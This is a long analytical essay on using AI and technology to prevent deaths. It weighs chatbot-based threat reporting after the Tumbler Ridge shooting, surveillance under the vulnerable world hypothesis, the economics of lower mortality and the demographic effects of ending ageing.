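Some attackers reveal their plans much earlier, and chatbots give companies a new way to learn of them. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

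O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that automated software had detected the account, but staff who reviewed it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before calling the police. The attacker had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that victims' relatives dispute the company's description of the review, claiming that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying he is "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

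According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software scans what users write, trained staff read the conversations it flags, and a smaller number of cases are investigated further. The company tells the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time for it to do so. O'Leary writes that under the newer rules OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. That is a weak test of the rules, since the company knew by then what the user had gone on to do.

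Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't break down those referrals by country or type of threat, or say how many led to an arrest. For a rough sense of scale, suppose ChatGPT has 500 million users (O'Leary mentions "hundreds of millions") and that they kill at the rate in the earlier example. About 25,000 of them would then kill someone within a year. Even if every referral concerned a different future killer, 200 referrals a quarter would cover only 800 of them a year, or about 3 per cent.

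ChatGPT's users may be less violent than average, and most killers probably never discuss their plans with a chatbot. Still, a company that reports people only on strong evidence will miss most killers. If it lowered the threshold until its software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of users, its staff would have to investigate 5 million innocent people.

A few cases show what happens after an AI company reports a user. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by *USA Today*, describes a 25-year-old man in Florida who told ChatGPT how he would rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI. Local police visited the woman and learned that he had been harassing her for weeks and that she had kept screenshots. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. OpenAI's report named a possible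 victim, who could confirm that the danger was real.

Other cases are less clear. Rijo also describes a Brazilian farmer held for 54 days after OpenAI reported him for discussing killing his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* describes a woman whom a reviewer at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported over an entry she had written to the chatbot. She now faces a charge of making a written threat. The Florida law applies only if another person could view the threat, so her case may depend on whether a conversation with a chatbot is private.

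Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that current software can't reliably tell a novelist inventing a murder from someone planning one. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* reports his view that a company can identify a credible threat only from patterns of behaviour across many sessions. If he is right, reducing false alarms will require more surveillance. That may deter people from confiding in a chatbot, including some who would have calmed down by doing so. It would also give anyone with a serious plan a reason to use a model on their own computer, where no company can read what they write.

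### Blocking the act

Machines that block violence directly can act after the intention is obvious, but only if they are very close by. Von Quednow (2026), in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*, describes drones that a remote operator can launch to break through windows and help clear classrooms. They may reach a gunman before the police do. But someone still has to recognise the attack, tell the operator where it is and avoid sending the drones after the wrong student, so they depend on the same detection that failed at Kenwood.

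Schools are also unusually easy to protect. They have fixed buildings, known occupants and adults in charge, and guns are almost never allowed there. But many murders happen in homes, between people who know each other, and often with a kitchen knife or bare hands. A machine can't take away the knife, because the family needs it to cook. It would have to watch the kitchen constantly and distinguish attempted murder from cooking, joking and self-defence within a second or two. Lem's novel and the philosophers' "God Machine" thought experiment both avoid this problem. In the novel, swarms of protective machines already fill the air, and the God Machine removes the murderous intention before anyone acts.

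Blocking particular methods of violence is easier than identifying who is dangerous. Locked doors and guns that fire only for their owners work without treating anyone as a suspect. Attackers can switch to another method, but the substitute is often less deadly. A society could prevent many deaths from ordinary violence this way without watching everyone.

### When one attacker could kill millions

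That would no longer be enough if a single attacker could destroy a city. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. His example is do-it-yourself biology that lets anyone with basic training kill millions of people.

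Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present state of the world, in which the police can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a weapon of mass destruction even if it killed them too.

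The argument for surveillance is that even a high success rate would probably let some attackers through. If one person in 100 million would use such a weapon, there are 80 such people in the world. A system with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of them would probably miss about eight. Assuming that the attempts are independent, its chance of stopping all 80 would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.02 per cent, and even odds of stopping them all would need a success rate of about 99.1 per cent per person. Preventing 90 per cent of ordinary murders would be a great success for a police force, but the same rate would almost certainly fail to prevent all of these attacks.

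Bostrom therefore imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear. It would send out encrypted video and sound, software would look for signs of forbidden activity, and human officers would check anything suspicious. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a press summary posted to a mailing list, gives his estimate that fitting everyone with a $140 tag would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's yearly output. Tags for 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion.

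Staffing costs would depend on how often the software raised false alarms. If it wrongly flagged each person once a year and an officer took ten minutes to check each alarm, the world would need about 740,000 full-time officers. If it wrongly flagged each person once a day, the world would need 270 million. So a global system looks affordable only if the software very rarely flags harmless behaviour.

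One reply, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't inevitable. The first point helps less than it seems to, because even if only eight people in the world wanted to use the weapon, the system would need about a 92 per cent chance of stopping each of them to have a 50 per cent chance of stopping them all. The second point is stronger, because governments can often control a dangerous technology through its materials. For example, they monitor uranium far more closely than they monitor physicists. This wouldn't work for a weapon that anyone could make from common ingredients, but nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible.

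*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* warns that a state able to watch everyone might become tyrannical. A reader commented that the essay had made Bostrom sound too sure of his remedy, and the author conceded the point. Bostrom offers the hypothesis as one reason for surveillance and global government, a reason that grows stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable, and he also discusses the risks of both. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true. It may justify preparing for such surveillance, or at least finding out which technologies would require it, long before it justifies monitoring anyone.

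### Who pays for the errors

Missing a killer harms the victims, while a false alarm harms the person wrongly flagged. In the first example, the test wrongly flagged about 222 people for every future killer it caught. Suppose that catching a killer saves a victim 40 years of life. If the police detained each of the 222 people for 66 days, the detainees would together lose about 40 years, as much as the victim gained. This perhaps overstates the harm by counting a day in custody as a day of life lost, but it also assumes that detention always prevents the murder. A short visit from a social worker would be much easier to justify, though it would stop fewer killers.

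The total number of days lost doesn't show who loses them. People with a history of mental illness, addiction or contact with the police are more likely to be flagged, and the British project counted even self-harm as a possible sign of danger. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor quoted by TechCentral.ie, warns that software for monitoring chats could also flag the speech of minority groups too often. People who are wrongly flagged may never find out, and so may be unable to correct the mistake.

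Companies that watch for signs of violence have their own interests in deciding what to report. After Tumbler Ridge, relatives, survivors, the province and the school district brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI for staying silent. OpenAI has asked a judge to dismiss them, arguing that it had no duty to warn and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae. If the plaintiffs win, companies will have a strong reason to report more people, and most of the extra false alarms will cost them very little. The Kenwood lawsuit gives companies a reason to report less, but only because armed police turned up and the students knew why they had come.

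Outsiders can't yet check whether companies strike a reasonable balance. British Columbia's attorney general says that OpenAI refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The company has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to particular statistics. To judge such a system, the public would need to know at least how many people it flagged, how many of them were dangerous and how many attackers it missed.

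## Economic effects of preventing most harm

Protection costs money that people could spend on other things. A city that buys automatic brakes for its buses has less left for schools, so it has to decide whether the lives saved justify the price. Economists have a standard method for such decisions, and some have used it to estimate that a large fall in deaths would be worth trillions of dollars. Most of that total is the value people place on being alive, which nobody would receive as cash. Prevention would reduce wages or profits for some people, including many who now earn their living from accidents, illness and crime.

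### The price of a small risk

The *value of a statistical life* is the amount that a group of people would together pay for small cuts in risk that prevent, on average, one death among them. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, illustrate it with wages. Suppose workers want an extra $500 a year to take a job that raises their annual chance of a fatal accident by 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 people take such jobs, one more of them dies each year on average, and their extra wages come to

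$500 × 10,000 = $5 million

The value of a statistical life is then $5 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not the price of any particular person, and it becomes less reliable as the risks get bigger. Few of these workers would accept $5 million to die for certain, and a family may spend everything it has on a child who is already ill.

Murphy and Topel value a life at $6.3 million, a figure the US Environmental Protection Agency has also used to judge its rules. Kegler and colleagues estimate that matching New York's injury death rate would save the United States $61 billion a year in medical costs and lost work. At Murphy and Topel's figure, the 48,400 lives saved would be worth about $305 billion, or five times as much. A government that counted only medical costs and lost work would therefore spend far too little on prevention.

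### What lower mortality would be worth

Murphy and Topel value a longer life by adding up the value of each extra year. A year is worth more than a person's pay for that year, because people also value their free time and value what they buy at more than its price. They estimate that a year of life is worth $373,000 to a 50-year-old man earning $60,000. They then calculate what Americans would gain if deaths from a given cause fell permanently by 10 per cent.

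| Cause of death | Value of a 10% reduction |
|---|---|
| All causes | $18.5 trillion |
| Heart and circulatory disease | $5.7 trillion |
| Cancer | $4.7 trillion |
| Accidents | $1.4 trillion |
| Road crashes (part of accidents) | $0.8 trillion |
| Suicide | $0.5 trillion |
| Homicide and killings by police | $0.4 trillion |

Each sum is a single total, in 2004 dollars, for everyone alive in 2000 and for future generations. Accidents, suicide and homicide make up about an eighth of the value for all causes of death. That is more than their share of deaths, because their victims tend to be young and lose more years of life.

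The table leaves out the cost of achieving the reductions, which can be large. Murphy and Topel estimate that Americans gained $95 trillion from the fall in mortality between 1970 and 2000, while the long-run cost of medical care rose by about $35 trillion. That is a good bargain overall. But in the 1990s the extra years gained by women of every age except infants were worth less than the extra spending on their care. (Better health during those years might make up the difference, but the calculation doesn't include it.)

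As with life expectancy, adding up the rows would understate the value of preventing all these harms at once, because progress against one cause makes progress against the others more valuable. Murphy and Topel find that the fall in mortality after 1970 raised the value of further progress by 18 per cent.

*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) uses a similar model to compare different ways of living longer. In one case, fewer people die before old age, but health still declines as it does now. A 40-year-old would pay about $232,000 for the first extra year of life expectancy and $173,000 for the tenth. In another case, ageing slows, so people are healthier and live longer. The first extra year is then worth $334,000 and the tenth $286,000. Near-complete prevention would therefore be worth more if ageing were also slowed, even for the same number of added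 years.

Scott and colleagues value slower ageing for the whole American population, including people not yet born, at about $38 trillion if it adds one year to life expectancy and $367 trillion if it adds ten. The larger sum is about 17 times annual US output, so Americans could not pay it. Spread over time at 2 per cent interest, it comes to $7.2 trillion a year, a third of output in 2019. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, a later international comparison by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, puts the benefit of one more year at about 4 to 5 per cent of output annually.

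The totals depend heavily on the value of a statistical life, which Scott and colleagues set at $11.5 million. Using the older study's $6.3 million, without adjusting for inflation, would reduce the $367 trillion total to about $200 trillion. The comparison between kinds of longer life is more reliable than the totals because changing this value affects every case in about the same proportion.

### Why richer people might spend more on safety

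Americans spent 5.2 per cent of their resources on health in 1950 and 15.4 per cent in 2000. People often attribute the increase to expensive new treatments. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, Hall and Jones (2007) argue that people wanted to invent and buy those treatments because an extra year of life gives a family another year to enjoy everything it already has, while a third car adds little for a family with two.

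The simplest version of their model assumes that people of all ages face the same risk of death and divide their income between health and everything else. The best division is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *L* / *U*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on health. *L* is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1 per cent, and *U* is the percentage by which a year's wellbeing rises when other spending rises by 1 per cent. In words, people should spend a larger share of their income on health the more that spending lengthens their lives and the less other spending improves their wellbeing.

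*U* falls as people grow richer. Suppose that the wellbeing from a year of life is 4 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Doubling *c* from 1 to 2 raises wellbeing from 3 to 3.5 and lowers *U* from 1/3 to 1/7. If *L* stays at 0.06, the ratio of health spending to other spending, *L*/*U*, rises from 0.18 to 0.42, and the health share of income rises from about 15 per cent to about 30 per cent.

These numbers are illustrative, but the full model gives similar ones. Hall and Jones calculate that the best share of spending to devote to health in the United States in 2050 would be more than 30 per cent in most versions of the model and between 23 and 45 per cent across all of them. The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If it loses value slowly enough, the best share falls over time.

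The evidence is mixed on whether people spend a larger share of their income on health as they grow richer. Countries tend to, and some studies find that the value of a statistical life rises about twice as fast as income. But within the United States, richer individuals spend a smaller share of their income on health than poorer ones. Hall and Jones reply that insurance hides what people would choose if they paid for themselves, which may be right but is hard to check.

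The spending model leaves out accidents and homicide, so applying the argument to safety in general takes a further step. The same reasoning should hold for anything that buys extra years, including guards and safer cars. But a protected society would not necessarily spend a third of its income on protection. In the simple model, a machine that doubled everyone's life expectancy regardless of their spending would leave *L* and the best share unchanged. If such machines prevented nearly all early deaths but people still aged, more spending would buy almost no extra life, so *L* and the best share would fall.

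### Savings to society and income lost

Preventing a car crash saves the parts, fuel and surgeon's time that the crash would have used up. It also means less work for repair garages. Society gains fully only once the mechanics who would have done the repairs are doing other work. Those who can't find any bear much of the cost of a change that benefits everyone else.

Estimates of the savings from preventing harm should exclude compensation payments, which transfer money between parties without making society as a whole poorer. When a driver's insurer pays an injured cyclist $30,000, the loss to society is the injury itself and the time that doctors, lawyers and claims staff spend on it. Preventing the injury would avoid those losses, but the $30,000 would not be an additional saving for the country.

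**Motor insurance.** Insurance claims give a rough measure of how much driverless cars could save. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers in the same areas. An early study covered 3.8 million miles but had to estimate how far the human drivers had driven, as *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out. The larger study covered 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injury, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Those were reductions of 88 and 92 per cent compared with human drivers, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance. Compared with human drivers in new cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability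 Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Because Waymo had only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 99 per cent.

Premiums may fall much less than crashes do, because sensors and cameras are expensive to repair. If crashes fell by 80 per cent but each one cost three times as much, insurers' payments would fall by only 40 per cent. 김 (2026), in *사고 줄이는 AI, 보험료는 왜 안 싸질까… 자율주행차 보험의 ‘역설’*, reports that South Korean insurance for self-driving business vehicles cost 3.7 per cent more than ordinary cover when it was introduced in 2020. The American insurer Lemonade charges half its usual rate per mile when a Tesla's driver-assistance software is in use. Other American insurers want better evidence before they charge less for automated miles. Their trade association has asked for claims data on how often automated cars crash,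 why, and what the repairs cost. Washington (2026) describes the dispute in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

Income from personal motor insurance premiums has already stopped growing in the United States. CollisionWeek's *Personal Auto Premium Volume Forecast to Decline in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast fall of 0.6 per cent. Driverless cars are very unlikely to be the reason, since all of Waymo's driving to date amounts to less than 0.01 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year. These premiums pay for most collision repairs, so a larger fall would affect garages and parts makers as well as insurers.

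Hospital costs would fall by a smaller percentage than injuries. Suppose a trauma unit costs $20 million a year to keep ready and treats 1,000 patients a year, which is $20,000 per patient. If prevention reduced the number of patients by 90 per cent and the unit stayed open, the cost would rise to $200,000 per patient. Closing the unit would save money, but the remaining patients would have a longer ambulance journey.

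People saved from an early death later need care for other illnesses. *Economic effects of healthy ageing* notes that many measures to improve older people's health may be worth their cost without reducing total spending. Larger savings might come from people being able to work. *The longevity dividend*, which argues for more research on ageing, puts the direct cost of chronic illness in the United States at $1.1 trillion a year and the total, including lost production, at $3.7 trillion. Prevention would remove only part of these costs. Much of the $1.1 trillion is also the income of nurses, doctors and drug companies, who would have reason to resist losing it.

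**Injury law.** American lawyers who represent injured people usually take a share of the compensation, often about a third. Fewer crashes would mean fewer clients. Some of the remaining cases would be more complicated, because the victim of a driverless car has no driver to sue. 김 describes an arrangement in which the insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever caused the fault, which might be the carmaker, the software developer or the fleet operator. A few large firms would probably do most of this work, while small practices that depend on ordinary crashes would shrink.

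The savings on police and prisons depend on how a protective system stops violence. If it changes people's motives, there are fewer criminals to arrest, try and imprison. If it only blocks attacks physically, the attackers have still committed crimes such as attempted murder and may still go to prison, so spending on prisons could stay high even in a society with almost no murders. Predictive systems also need people to check their alarms, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people if a system monitored the whole world. Some detectives and prison guards might take these jobs, but their wages would reduce the savings.

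### Organs for transplant

Some transplanted organs come from people killed in accidents, so preventing accidents can harm patients waiting for a transplant. *Donorcycles* (Dickert-Conlin, Elder and Moore, 2011) studied American states that repealed laws requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets. Organ donations from people killed in motor accidents rose by about 10 per cent. Nearly all of the increase came from men, who make up over 90 per cent of motorcyclists killed, and donations after other kinds of death did not change. Both facts suggest that the repeals caused the rise.

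The study estimates that each death of a rider without a helmet prevents or delays up to 0.33 deaths among people waiting for organs. At that upper limit, a helmet law that saves three riders leads to about one additional or earlier death on the waiting list, so the law still saves lives overall, but its net benefit is about a third smaller than the number of riders saved.

Only a minority of organ donors die in road crashes. Many others die of strokes, heart attacks or drug overdoses, so a system that also prevented those deaths would reduce the supply of organs much further. Living donors could still give a kidney or part of a liver, but not a heart.

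Medical progress could end the organ shortage by reducing the need for transplants or by providing other organs. Better treatment of diabetes and high blood pressure would prevent much kidney failure. Surgeons have also begun to transplant kidneys from genetically modified pigs, and one of the first lasted about nine months. If AI systems prevented nearly all disease and injury, few people would need a transplant. But if driverless cars reduced the supply of donor organs in the 2030s and replacements didn't arrive until the 2050s, people who needed transplants in between would face a worse shortage than today's. Governments could reduce the harm by making donation easier and funding research on artificial organs before the supply falls.

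### Who gets protection first

If companies sell protection to whoever will pay most, rich people will get it first, even where it would help poor people just as much. Suppose a device cuts its wearer's annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000. A rich customer might pay $500 a year for it and a poor one only $50. These amounts imply values per statistical life of $5 million and $500,000. The difference reflects how much money the customers have, not how much they want to live. American regulators avoid this problem by using one average value for everybody, but companies have no reason to do so.

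Companies also decide where to offer protection. Roy and Sriram (2026) report in *Hyundai-Backed Driverless Robotaxis Launch on Uber in Las Vegas* that Motional has started commercial driverless rides in Las Vegas through Uber's app. The city suits a taxi firm because it has wide roads and many paying visitors. Most road deaths happen in poorer countries, which mostly lack both the income and the detailed maps that such firms look for.

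Public funding of protection also has an economic justification. A driverless car protects pedestrians as well as its owner, but buyers may ignore the benefit to pedestrians, and too few people will then buy one unless the government pays part of the price. Other private protection shifts harm onto neighbours. A robot guard can send burglars to the house next door, and a street where every house has one may be little safer than before. Public patrols that protect the whole street would avoid this waste.

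In the long run, access depends more on price than on ownership. Software is cheap to copy, so a system that runs on ordinary phones could spread quickly even if a private company sold it. Treatments for ageing, however, might need years of individual medical care. Scott and colleagues expect wide access if treatments are cheap and serious distribution problems if they are not. People who couldn't afford treatment might die at 80 while their neighbours expected to live for centuries.

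### The price of refusing

Insurance prices could make human driving rare without a ban. If an insurer halves its rate for automated miles, people who drive themselves will pay twice as much per mile as those who don't, though they may find a discount for automated driving more acceptable than a penalty for human driving.

Car insurance could keep getting more expensive for people who refuse to switch to driverless cars, even if they drive no worse than before. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers and can't tell the careful drivers from the careless ones. The 80 careful drivers each cost it an average of $500 a year in claims, and the 20 careless ones $2,000, so it charges everyone $800 to break even. If 79 of the careful drivers switch to driverless cars, the insurer must charge the remaining 21 customers about $1,930 each to break even, which is nearly four times what the one careful driver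 left costs it.

Insurers can also influence which machines people can use. Insurance Daily's *Οι ασφαλιστικές “ρυθμιστές” της μελλοντικής κινητικότητας* (2026) argues that they will act as gatekeepers, since a company can't run driverless cars on public roads without insurance. Many standard policies don't suit such machines, and PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that insurers are now writing new ones. A few cautious insurers could thus settle public safety questions that voters might expect their government to decide.

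Employers would have similar reasons to insist on protection. A haulage company that pays for its drivers' injuries might require them to wear a sensor that detects tiredness. The sensor could prevent crashes, but it might also reveal who drinks, who is ill and who is pregnant. A driver can refuse to wear it only if she can find another job, which is harder once every haulage company has the same rule. A law could let insurers charge people who refuse for the extra risk, but forbid employers to dismiss them for refusing. It could also limit what insurers and employers may do with the data.

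### If prevention came quickly

Most of these estimates assume that the rest of the economy changes slowly or not at all. Hall and Jones assume that income keeps growing at 2.31 per cent a year, as it did from 1950 to 2000, and project a life expectancy of only about 81 or 82 by 2050. If AI made people much richer or cured most diseases within a decade, their figures for 2050 would be useless, although the reasoning behind their formula might still hold. Murphy and Topel value a 10 per cent cut in deaths using wages and interest rates from a world in which people die at the usual ages, so multiplying their result by nine does not give the value of a 90 per cent cut.

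In their main calculation, Scott and colleagues assume that ageing slows down immediately. This makes the benefits larger, because people who are already old gain too. Goldman and colleagues (2013) assumed a gradual change and valued a gain of 2.2 years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. After adjusting for other differences, Scott and colleagues get about $21 trillion for a similar gain, and they attribute the remaining gap to the speed of the change.

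*Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* describes the two studies as 270-fold apart, but this seems to be a mistake, because it compares one year's benefit with a total for all years. Dividing $7.1 trillion by 50 years gives $0.14 trillion a year, and $38 trillion is about 270 times that. A threefold disagreement is still large, but it's normal for this kind of forecast.

None of these models includes the cost of finding new work for people whose jobs disappear, which depends mostly on how quickly the jobs go. Suppose that 100,000 people handle motor insurance claims and that 3 per cent of them retire or leave each year. If the need for them halved over 23 years, employers could stop hiring and nobody would be laid off. If it halved in five years, about 86,000 people would remain for 50,000 jobs, and 36,000 would be laid off. Faster prevention would save more lives but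 put more people out of work, often in towns where a hospital or prison is the main employer. Governments could pay for retraining out of the savings, but they would need to plan it before the jobs disappeared.

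## Longer lives, population and the turnover of generations

Preventing deaths makes a population larger, but how much larger depends on whether people still age. If they do, the growth soon stops. The size of a steady population equals its annual births multiplied by its average lifespan, so a country with 100,000 births a year and a life expectancy of 79 has 7.9 million people. Machines that cut the risk of death by 90 per cent at every age would raise life expectancy to about 106 and the population to 10.6 million. Most of the extra 2.7 million people would be over 65.

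### Why births matter more than deaths

If medicine also treats ageing, few people die in any given century, and population size depends mostly on births. The demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova explain in *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* that if women have fewer than two children on average, the population approaches an upper limit.

Take a million young adults who never die, and suppose that women in every generation have 1.5 children. Each generation is then three quarters the size of the one before, and the total approaches

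1,000,000 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + …) = 1,000,000 / (1 − 0.75) = 4,000,000

After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, the population is about 3.8 million. The limit on population rises steeply as fertility approaches two children per woman. It is 20 million at 1.9 children, and at two the population grows without limit.

The calculation assumes that women have 1.5 children in their whole lives. If medicine kept them fertile for centuries and couples had 1.5 children *every century*, the population would grow by about three quarters each century without limit. Present fertility rates can't show which would happen, because no woman has yet been able to have children after age 100.

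World fertility is also still above two children per woman. The UN (2024) puts it at 2.3, down from 3.3 around 1990. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it has already fallen to about 2.2, which they consider roughly enough to keep today's world population steady (IntelliNews, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If nobody died, even 2.2 children per woman would be enough for endless growth.

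Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010) give the most detailed projection for a single country in *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging*. They chose Sweden, which has very good records and fertility below two children per woman, and started from its 2005 population of 9 million. The table shows their results as reported by More in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*.

| Assumption | Change in population by 2105 |
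|---|---|
| Nobody receives treatment | down by a third |
| 10% of people stop ageing | −28% |
| 10% stop ageing at first, then 1% more each year, while 5% always refuse | −13.5% |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | +22% |
| From age 40, everyone's risk of death falls to a ten-year-old's | +47% |

In this projection, people who stop ageing at 60 keep roughly a 60-year-old's risk of death, so the median lifespan is 134 years for men and 180 for women, far short of Bostrom's 1,400-year average. The last row better represents a world in which medicine has fully treated ageing, and even there Sweden would have only about 13 million people after a century.

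The SENS/Methuselah Foundation, which supports anti-ageing research, sponsored the study, according to Fight Aging!'s *A Reminder That Overpopulation Will Never Be an Issue*. The choice of Sweden made a reassuring conclusion more likely. A country with four children per woman would grow rapidly with the same treatment, though such a country would be growing rapidly anyway.

More also quotes the demographer S. Jay Olshansky, who argued in 2002 that the American population would grow more slowly without any deaths than it did during the post-war baby boom. Olshansky said the population would double in 53 years with 15 births a year per thousand people, though that birth rate gives about 47 years. Growth would slow if women continued to have fewer than two children on average, because people who had finished having children would make up an increasing share of the population.

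### Pensions, jobs and families

If everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 79, a population of steady size has about 3.2 workers per pensioner, because each person works for 45 years and is retired for 14. If people die at 106 and still retire at 65, the ratio falls to 1.1. They would have to work until about 86 to restore the old ratio.

Whether people could work past 65 depends on ageing. If people still age, many 80-year-olds will be too frail for most jobs even if machines keep them alive, so later retirement would solve only part of the pension problem. If medicine treats ageing, the problem comes entirely from the rule that people retire at 65. Nobody could fund a thousand years of retirement with 45 years of work, but a healthy 80-year-old wouldn't need to retire. Pensions would therefore be harder to fix if people still age, even though their lives would be shorter.

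A fixed retirement age already makes longer lives more expensive. The share of Americans' extra years gained after the age of 65 has risen from less than 20 per cent at the start of the twentieth century to over 75 per cent now, according to a study quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Most Gains in Life Expectancy are Now Realized Late in Life*. But working habits can change. *The longevity dividend* reports that workers over 50 account for 90 per cent of the past decade's increase in European employment.

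Sanderson and Scherbov (2015), in *Faster increases in human life expectancy could lead to slower population aging*, propose judging who is old by how many years people have left instead of how many they have lived. A population can then age more slowly when life expectancy rises faster. If the risk of death stayed constant throughout life, a 900-year-old would have as many years left, on average, as a 25-year-old, so nobody would count as old by this measure.

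Young people might find it hard to get good jobs if nobody retired. An organisation with 90 senior posts, each held for 30 years, fills three of them a year. If people held each post for 300 years, it would fill about one every three years. Fixed terms would solve this, and people might not want the same job for 300 years anyway. They would also have more reason to retrain, since four years of study would be a small part of a career that lasts centuries.

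People would inherit later or not at all. If people die at 106, a child born when her parents were 30 inherits at 76. If they don't age, she may never inherit, while her parents' savings keep growing. At 3 per cent interest after inflation, $100,000 becomes about $37 million in 200 years. Families can already keep a fortune that long, but deaths divide it among heirs and give the government a chance to tax it. A government could instead tax wealth every year. An annual tax of 1.7 per cent takes about the same share of a fortune over 30 years as a single 40 per cent inheritance tax.

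If people lived much longer, children would become rare in a population of steady size, whatever rules a society adopted. With an average lifespan of 80 years, a population of 8 billion has 100 million births a year, and a quarter of its people are under 20. With an average lifespan of 1,400 years, it has fewer than 6 million births a year, and only about 1.4 per cent are under 20. A society without ageing could have more children only by letting its population grow. Each child might get a lot of attention, since a child whose ancestors had all survived would have 30 living parents, grandparents, great-grandparents and great-great-grandparents.

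### Whether death renews institutions

With so few young people, the same ideas and leaders might dominate for centuries. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim by comparing the subfields of 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still doing research, with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

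After a death, the scientist's collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers relative to the comparison subfields, and other researchers published 8.6 per cent more. Many of these other researchers came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas, and their papers were especially likely to be among the most cited. Few of the dead scientists had directly controlled grants or journals, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had mostly stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure.

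This is good evidence that a leading scientist can keep newcomers out, but weaker evidence that scientific progress depends on scientists dying. The newcomers' total output did not rise, because they published less in other subfields. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they call the effect on society's welfare ambiguous, because a dominant figure may also help a young subfield settle on shared methods.

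The scientists' median age at death was 61, and the effect was small and uncertain for those who died older. The study therefore compares careers that ended early with careers of ordinary length. It can't show what would happen if one person led a subfield for 200 years, or whether retirement would open the subfield as much as death does.

The results also apply only partly to politics and wealth. A biologist can publish in a rival's subfield while the rival is alive, but a politician can't become president while someone else holds the office, so long-lived leaders might block newcomers more completely in politics than in science. But death may also bring less change in politics and wealth than in science. Azoulay and colleagues found signs that fewer outsiders entered a field when the dead scientist's collaborators were close-knit or controlled funding. A ruling party or a rich family is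 often close-knit and in control of money, and can pass an office or a fortune to a chosen successor.

### Rulers who do not die

The futurist Anders Sandberg disputes the common fear that treating ageing would let dictators rule forever. In an interview quoted in *Against immortality?*, a 2022 forum discussion, he says that few dictators die of natural causes and most lose power to ambitious people around them. If a dictator who didn't age had a 5 per cent chance of losing power each year, he would rule for 20 years on average and have a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a century.

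A commenter on the LessWrong post *Forever Leaders* points out that averages can mislead here. Freedom from ageing would not have helped a leader who was murdered two weeks after taking office, but it would probably have helped Stalin. A dictator with only a 0.5 per cent annual chance of losing power would rule for 200 years on average. Sandberg's reply also assumes that coups and assassinations continue. A system that prevented most violence would protect the dictator too, and ageing might have been the main threat left to him.

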